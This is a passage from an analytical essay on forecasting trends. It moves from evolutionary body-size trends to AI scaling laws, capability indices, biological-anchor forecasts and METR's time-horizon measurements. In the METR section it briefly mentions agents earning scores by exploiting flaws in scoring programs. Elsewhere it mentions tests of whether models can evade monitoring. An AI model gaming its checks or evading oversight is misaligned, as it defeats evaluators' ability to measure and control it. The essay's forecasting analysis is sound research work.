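A forecaster can project either kind of trend without assuming that anyone wants it to continue. But a projection of a passive trend applies to the group, not to its members. In the coin-flip example, a lineage at size 40 is as likely to shrink as to grow at the next step, even while the average of all 10,000 lineages is rising. Gregory reports that McShea made the same point about intelligence in primates. We can expect further increases in our own line if that trend is driven, but if it is passive, humans are far from the wall and are as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

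A passive trend also slows over time, and stops if the group reaches an upper limit or stops spreading. A driven trend can continue at the same pace, but only while the push lasts. Roy, Brännström and Dieckmann (2024), in *Ecological determinants of Cope’s rule and its inverse*, simulated species that compete with and eat one another. When the risk of extinction was low, species evolved larger bodies until the community became stable. When the risk was higher, the top predator kept getting larger until it died out, and a smaller species then grew to take its place and died out in turn. When competition was also strong, the cycle ran towards smaller sizes. Clauset (2012) describes a similar conflict in real mammals, where larger size brings short-term advantages but raises the long-term risk of extinction.

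A projection from the mammal record could have failed badly when the dinosaurs died out. The mammals in Alroy's data averaged 150 grams in the last million years before that extinction and 1.01 kg in the first million years after it. At 4% per million years, that rise would have taken almost 50 million years. Alroy suggests that the loss of large land animals made room for large mammals. Nobody could have predicted that loss from the earlier sizes of mammals.

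The later extinction reversed the trend. Alroy's data weakly suggest that the size increase per new species grew over time, from 2.7% at the start of the age of mammals to 21% near the end of the last ice ages. A forecaster then would have had good reason to expect larger mammals, but North America lost its mammoths, giant ground sloths and most of its other very large mammals, probably in part because people hunted them. Based on the figures in Lindholm and Close, these losses cut the median weight of the continent's mammals from 0.13 kg to 0.08 kg.

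Jonathan Payne, who led the research on sea animals, told Stanford News that anyone who extrapolates from short time scales will "absolutely be wrong about the rate, and possibly also the direction". His claim is too strong as a general rule, since Alroy's short-term bias came within about 15% of the long-term rate. But it is a fair warning about trends whose cause the forecaster doesn't know.

### Does evolution have goals after all?

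A critic might reply that natural selection is a kind of purpose. McShea (2023) defends a similar view in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*. He counts a process as goal directed if, like a homing torpedo, it returns to its course after a disturbance and can find that course from many starting points. His example is the white-throated rail, a bird that flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra. The island probably had no predators, and the birds there lost the ability to fly. Rising seas later drowned the island and its flightless birds. After the island re-emerged, the same species colonised it again and lost flight a second time.

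On this view, most evolutionary trends are goal directed to some degree. Trends that arise purely from probability, as in the coin-flip example, are not. But McShea denies that there is any intention behind evolution or that any trend is inevitable. If a critic accepts goals of this sort, it becomes easier to defend the claim that nothing reaches a distant level without a goal, but that claim no longer requires an agent with intentions.

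Evolution also weakens the idea that only a planner can produce a complicated design. Eyes have many parts that must work together, and they evolved dozens of times because each small improvement in vision was useful in itself. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years to do this, so their evolution doesn't show that an unplanned process can work quickly.

### Do small AI models improve too?

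Applying the same tests to AI means checking whether only the best models improve or whether small and cheap ones do too. If developers were trying things at random, the record would still rise, because each new attempt might beat it, but the typical model of a given size would get no better.

Comparing models of similar size is more useful here than tracking the minimum capability. Anyone can still train a bad model, just as bacteria still exist, and the minimum rises when companies withdraw old models, even if no model has improved. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored about 46% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%. Its 2024 successor, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 67%. Google's PaLM scored 69% in 2022 with 540 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini matched that in 2024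 with 3.8 billion, about 142 times fewer.

This is what a driven trend should look like, with some qualifications. Developers often train small models on text that larger ones wrote, so small models don't improve independently of larger ones. Exam scores can also exaggerate progress, and Microsoft acknowledged that Phi-3-mini was too small to store much factual knowledge. Comparing each model with its predecessor is another weakness, because companies seldom release a successor that is worse overall. This selection helps to drive the trend, much as natural selection does, but it also hides failed attempts that might show the next step getting harder.

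The push comes from developers and their customers, and it has been strongest for text and software, where training data are plentiful and a computer can often check the answer. Robots have improved more slowly, so predicting their progress from the pace of language models would be the same mistake as predicting the size of sea urchins from the rate at which mammals evolved larger bodies.

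## Scaling laws: predicting language models from computing power

AI developers try to make their models more capable, and since 2020 they have had formulas for predicting how much a given increase in resources will improve them. These formulas, called *scaling laws*, are fitted to data and relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power. They are the most exact extrapolations in AI, and none of their terms refers to a model's goals.

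### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to score a model. The developer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The *loss* on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 1% gives 4.61. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a long text, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

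In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a program works out whether raising or lowering each of the model's parameters would reduce the loss. It adjusts them all slightly, then repeats the process with new text, often millions of tokens at a time. Better prediction brings other abilities with it. For example, a model that can multiply will do better at predicting what follows "17 × 24 =". *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Pachocki thinks most other AI techniques only use the intelligence this produces.

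The training program measures the model's loss and adjusts the model to reduce it, which doesn't require the model to want a low loss. Natural selection likewise made mammals larger without any mammal wanting large descendants. When someone later asks the finished model for a recipe, nobody calculates a loss. Training may still give a model goals of some kind, but a forecast of the loss doesn't depend on whether it does.

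### The formula

The best-known scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss on text the model has not seen.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a set how much loss comes from the model being too small, and how fast this falls as N grows.
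- B and b do the same for having too little data.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published constants for this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022): E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. The table applies them to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
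|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so Gopher and Chinchilla took similar amounts of computing power, 5.0 × 10²³ and 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size but has the lower loss, because Gopher was trained on too little data. Training the imaginary model would take 100 times as much computing power as training Chinchilla, but would only halve the part of the loss above E.

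Gopher's developers had followed the best advice of the time. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data or computing power grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised a developer with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One reason for the difference was that the 2020 experiments had not adjusted a training setting to the length of each run. The smooth trend was real, but for two years developers used it to build models that were too large for the amount of data they were trained on.

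The constants are also less certain than they look. In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett, who later founded Mechanize, worked with a colleague to reconstruct DeepMind's data from a published graph. They refitted the formula and estimated E at 1.82. The original constants give the imaginary model a loss of 1.814, just below the minimum the refitted formula allows for a model of any size. The estimate of this minimum has little effect on a forecast for the next model, but a large effect on a forecast several steps ahead.

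### A loss curve that bent downwards

Developers have successfully used scaling laws on real models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Companies then mostly stopped publishing such figures, until Pachocki released OpenAI's in November 2026.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

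These losses are easier to picture as probabilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives Pachocki's figure for GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%, and the loss of 0.76 at which a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics corresponds to 47%. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the two sets can't be compared.

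Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to the middle of that range in about five months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one. A forecaster who extended the old trend in January 2026 would therefore have been badly wrong within a year.

The scaling law may still hold. It relates loss to model size and data, while OpenAI's graph relates loss to dates, so the curve could bend because the company spent more on training or found better methods. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against computing power, which would separate the two explanations.

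The bend may also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord distrusts the measurements and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so unless the company corrected for this, the later models' losses look too high. But that change came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a bend in 2026. Mowshowitz also doubts that the acceleration is an illusion.

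After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score on a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a program. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used over 400,000 hours of computing on AI chips, in which performance followed an S-curve as computing power grew. The curve correctly predicted the later part of a run of 100,000 chip-hours. But different training recipes levelled off at different levels of performance, so the curve for one recipe doesn't show the limit of reinforcement learning in general.

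### What a lower loss lets a model do

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not establish step three of the trend argument, the claim that a certain level matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make this point in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*. They accept that extending a steady line for another year or two often works, but they object that nobody knows in advance what loss corresponds to what level of chess skill, let alone to the ability to kill everyone. Developers can only find out by training the model. When Pachocki published his graph, Yudkowsky replied, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on it.

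This is largely because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a hard mathematics problem, and a new model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. That drop would be too small to see on OpenAI's graph, even though the new model would be far more useful to a mathematician.

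Small improvements in accuracy at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will do so in about 90% of attempts.

Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic about abilities that smaller models already have to some degree. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, because those models could already solve some of the problems. For problems that every small model failed, OpenAI had no successes to fit a trend to. Pachocki's forecast of "transformative capabilities" has the same weakness. He gives the loss at which he expects them but doesn't say what they will be, so it will be hard to tell whether he was right.

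Reinforcement learning widens the gap because it can change what a model does while barely changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, used to show this. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
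|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability, not an upper one.

Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits to their models' loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Faisal says he would rather base limits on a capability score combined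 with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A forecaster can extrapolate test results directly instead of inferring ability from loss, but a single test cannot measure progress over many years. Models from 2019 and 2023 would both score zero on FrontierMath, and two recent models would both get nearly everything right on an old test.

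Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. If some models took both an easy and a medium test, and others took both a medium and a hard one, the overlaps make it possible to rank them all. Their formula is an S-curve:

score = σ(k × (C − H))

C is the model's capability, H is the test's difficulty, and k sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. When C equals H, the model scores 50%. With k = 1, a model one unit above the test's difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. A computer adjusts every C, H and k to fit the real scores as closely as possible. The scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

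On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula doesn't include dates or computing power, so the steady rise isn't built into the method. Capability also predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithm.

The forecast has held up for about a year. Epoch AI publishes an index built in the same way, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The forecast growth of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year on this index. Extending that growth from GPT-5 gives about 164 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

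An earlier forecaster would have done much worse. Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but only 6 a year for models without reasoning. A forecast that extended the slower pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, would have given about 144 for September 2026. That is 22 points too low, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

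The faster pace may not mean that progress will keep speeding up. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separates the index by company and finds that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, each company gained once from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. This is simpler than supposing that AI is accelerating its own development, although the data for each company are sparse. It would also make the forecast more modest, since a company can adopt the technique only once.

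The index helps close the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but mainly for tests that some models can already partly do. It does much less for abilities that no model has. Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, because almost every model still fails them and the data come from the flat part of the S-curve. They also admit that a number such as 2.6 means little by itself.

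A single capability score also omits differences between models. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Two models with the same score can therefore pose different risks and be useful to different people.

Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. We need such a scale to say that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. In Ho and colleagues' index, the size of a unit depends on the assumed S-curve. Another reasonable curve could stretch parts of the scale and turn a straight line into a bent one, though the order of the models would mostly stay the same.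 An index is therefore better evidence for how models rank, such as GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5, than for straight-line growth in capability.

### Forecasting AI from the brain

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It estimated when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No model was near that level at the time. None of the forecast's inputs concerned what the AI would want, but one was how much people would pay to train it.

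She began with the brain, which may perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person lives through about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 32, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. This is one possible estimate of the computing power that AI would need. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in the course of evolution leading to humans performed about 10⁴¹ operations.

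Cotra gave most weight to the anchors between these extremes. For these, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and used machine learning experiments to estimate how many training examples it would need. The total computation also depends on how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. Cotra considered ranges from seconds or minutes up to years. Moving from her short range to her long one increases the computation needed for training about a millionfold.

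She then extended three trends. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computing power needed every two to three years. The largest training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, and spending would keep growing. In each year she compared the computing power developers could afford with what each anchor required. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

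Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount an AI needs. He gave the analogy that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI arrives when computers can draw 20 watts. He also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI in about 2010. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and thought the date depended on discoveries that her model couldn't represent.

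The same complaint appears in a parody about a Victorian who plots the improvement of ships and extends the line until they reach space. This extrapolation fails the mechanism test that gunpowder failed, because a ship needs water to float on. Whether the parody applies to Cotra depends on whether neural networks in 2020 had a similar built-in limit or, like early rockets, could get there with further improvement. She bet that making the networks larger and training them for longer would keep working, and so far that bet has done well.

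In Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), six years after the report, Scott Alexander credits it with foreseeing the AI boom and says that its assumptions mostly survived challenges from its contemporaries. But he thinks its headline date was about twenty years too late, since most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra herself had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022.

Her forecast of computing power was not the main problem. In 2020 a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations. After two halvings in price, $1 billion would have bought about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. That is close to the highest estimate that Our World in Data lists for any model, 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, even though she made the forecast six years earlier.

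Her estimate of algorithmic progress was much too low. Halving the requirement every two and a half years makes training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, or about 5 times over six years. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or more than 46,000 times over six years. Even at threefold a year, closer to earlier estimates for language models, the gain is 729 times. The assumption of long waits for feedback also looks mistaken so far. Pretraining gives a model feedback after every token, and much of what it learns carries over to long tasks.

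Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come sooner than Cotra forecast and that new methods would matter more than she allowed. He was less right that her approach contained no information. A forecaster who kept her structure and only raised her estimate of the trend in algorithmic progress would have reached a much earlier date.

### When better methods outweigh more computing power

*Algorithmic progress* means needing less computing power to train a model with the same ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer because it also covers better training data. The change from Gopher to Chinchilla is a simple example. By the 2022 formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss using less than a third of Gopher's computing power.

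Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates of the number of operations had usually been too high. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers need it to test new methods.

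Forecasts based on computing power alone therefore have two problems. First, their data are poor, because the database that Our World in Data uses has no computing power estimate for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. Second, even correct figures would leave out about half of the growth in *effective* computing power, which also counts gains from better algorithms. Computing power for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If algorithms add a sixfold gain a year, effective computing power grows about 26-fold a year, and algorithms contribute 55% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

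If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. That would make it harder for governments to limit dangerous AI by monitoring large data centres. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough for such AI. A reply points out that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, not all, so its strongest may have needed more.

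A forecaster can't simply multiply growth in computing power by growth in algorithmic efficiency and extend the result, because some algorithmic improvements work better at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient with 10¹⁷. If the supply of chips stopped growing, part of what now looks like algorithmic progress would slow down as well.

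How much it would slow is unclear. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing power researchers used to develop 36 innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By its estimate, researchers could have developed about half of them even if they had been limited to eight modern AI chips. For the innovations that took significant resources, however, the amount needed has doubled every year. Experiments that use little computing power may be enough to discover many of the methods, but the largest gains from using them still go to whoever has the most chips.

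## Task length: extrapolating what AI agents can complete

Capability indices have no natural unit, so it is hard to say what an extra point means. The time horizon instead measures AI capability by how much working time a skilled person needs for the same tasks. The idea came from an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI agents usually had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours.

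### From timed attempts to a trend line

METR measures a task's length by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and counted an attempt as failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four attempts for a typical task. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate.

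Each AI model then tries every task, normally six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes of human work. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

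Suppose a model has β = 1 and a horizon of two hours. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 1. The model has a 73% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 27% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 12% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which means a constant doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the steady growth it finds is not a product of the method.

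A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A set of short tasks doesn't count as a long one, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

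### Every task comes with a goal

Each of METR's tasks includes written instructions and a scoring program, so the agent always has an assigned goal. An agent with its own goals and one without would get the same horizon if they completed the same tasks. As with TasteVal's research problems, the results therefore measure capability and provide no evidence about propensity.

METR even removes some behaviour that might provide such evidence. Its staff look for runs in which the agent earned its score by a trick, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct the results. This is sensible for measuring capability, but an agent's choice of a trick over the intended work reflects its propensities.

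Developers supply the purpose behind the rise in task length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Most of METR's tasks can be checked this way, so they cover the work that developers have found easiest to train for.

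### One graph, several rates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196.5 days. For models released from 2023 onwards, it fell from 165.3 days with the old tasks to 130.8 with the new ones. For models released from 2024 onwards, it was 88.6 days.

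Part of this speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The new task set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

The choice of rate soon makes a large difference. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The forecast for a later date is

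horizon = 12 hours × 2^(days since 5 February / doubling time)

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Early September 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 25 hours | 38 hours |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 69 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 63 hours | 157 hours |

The starting point is even less certain than the rate. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a 130.8-day doubling time could give 30 to 377 hours at the end of the year. At that rate, going from the bottom of the interval to the top would take about 16 months.

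It was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The results had also become more sensitive to the details of the analysis. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian note that the original plot ended there.

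On 20 November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 110 days.

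GPT-6 Astra had been released by September, and a 40-hour week is close to the 37 hours that the trend from 2023 gives for that month. This is encouraging for extrapolation, but it is only one approximate match, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The trend from 2019, the longest record, gives only 25 hours.

The doubling time seems less uncertain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without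 changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length could change the slope of the trend line. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their recorded times would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and AI would be improving faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### The S-curve and the models that followed

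The February 2026 paper that forecast a plateau used METR's older data. Ge and colleagues took 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and fitted

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

In this formula, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it reaches its midpoint. The fitted values minimise the squared error in minutes, and the resulting curve is typically off by about five minutes.

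Because the S-curve's error is measured in minutes, the curve fits 2025 closely, but the early models that made the growth look exponential have almost no influence on it. GPT-2's horizon, for example, was about two seconds. A curve that put it at 200 seconds would be wrong by a factor of 100 but would miss by only 3.3 minutes, less than the S-curve's typical error. The same mistake would have counted heavily in METR's logarithmic fit.

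METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data because small differences in the early part of the curve can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025, when leading models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so theirs must have had a low ceiling, about three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had probably passed that ceiling already. METR (2026) estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR had added the model to the graph in December, but Ge and colleagues didn't include it. Opus 4.6 clearly exceeded the ceiling, since even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above it.

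Their two-part model lasted longer. It multiplied a curve for basic models by a curve for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

This forecast tracked METR's original exponential until July 2026. That exponential, extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, gives a horizon of about 6.4 hours for that month. The reasoning curve would have just passed its midpoint by then, so it could at most double. If the curve for basic models had nearly levelled off, the plateau would have been no higher than about 13 hours. A 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about three times that.

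The mechanism also did badly, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, long after basic models were supposed to have passed their midpoint. Ge and colleagues had allowed for another breakthrough, and someone could argue that one happened. In that case the model could still be right, though the forecast would still be wrong.

However, the exponential forecast was also too low. The original seven-month doubling, extended from the same model, gives about eight hours for September 2026. The new tasks account for some of the difference from 40 hours, but probably not a factor of five. Ge and colleagues had asked whether growth would slow down, but the larger error in both forecasts came from growth speeding up.

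### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Alexander ranks the S-curve paper first among his examples of plateaus predicted too soon. On Astral Codex Ten, he uses two geysers to illustrate his default, Lindy's law (the expectation that a trend will last about as long as it already has). According to a sign, one geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, so a visitor would need extraordinary luck to arrive in the hour before it erupts again. Another last erupted ten minutes ago, so an eruption within the next hour seems quite likely.

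His figure of a 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a trend has lasted t years and will last T years in total. If we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, the fraction already over, t/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another s years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). Since all fractions are equally likely, the chance of this is

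t / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, the formula gives 7/9, which leaves the 22%. The average remaining life is infinite under this formula because extremely long lives carry so much weight, so "about as long again" has to mean the median.

The same formula also follows if we assume that the trend has a constant risk of ending each year, and that every possible size of that risk seemed equally likely at the start. Because the trend has already lasted seven years, high risks are implausible, and averaging over the remaining possibilities again gives 7/9.

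Neither assumption fits AI well. The first problem is the starting date. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative to 2019, which lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years to 18%. But he also says the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's data suggest that progress sped up around the start of 2024. Counting from then, the trend was about 2.4 years old when he wrote in May 2026, so its chance of changing within two years was 2/4.4, or 45%.

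The 22% chance of a change of shape includes futures in which AI improves faster, so the chance of a plateau is lower than 22%.

People don't look at trends at random moments either. They start to argue about a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its course. Stine drew his speed curve only eight years before the human record stopped rising. If a trend lasts 20 years, a forecaster who predicts every year that it will continue for at least as long as it already has will be right for the first ten years and wrong for the last ten. The rule gives the correct odds over the whole period, but if most forecasts come near the end, most will be wrong.

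The rule also assumes we know nothing else about how long something will last. It gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, which is wrong because we know how long people live. Nobody has comparable data on how long AI trends last, but forecasters know something about chip supply and how long companies can keep raising their spending. That evidence should replace the rule's estimate, whether it points to a longer trend or a shorter one.

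### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for every model, that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

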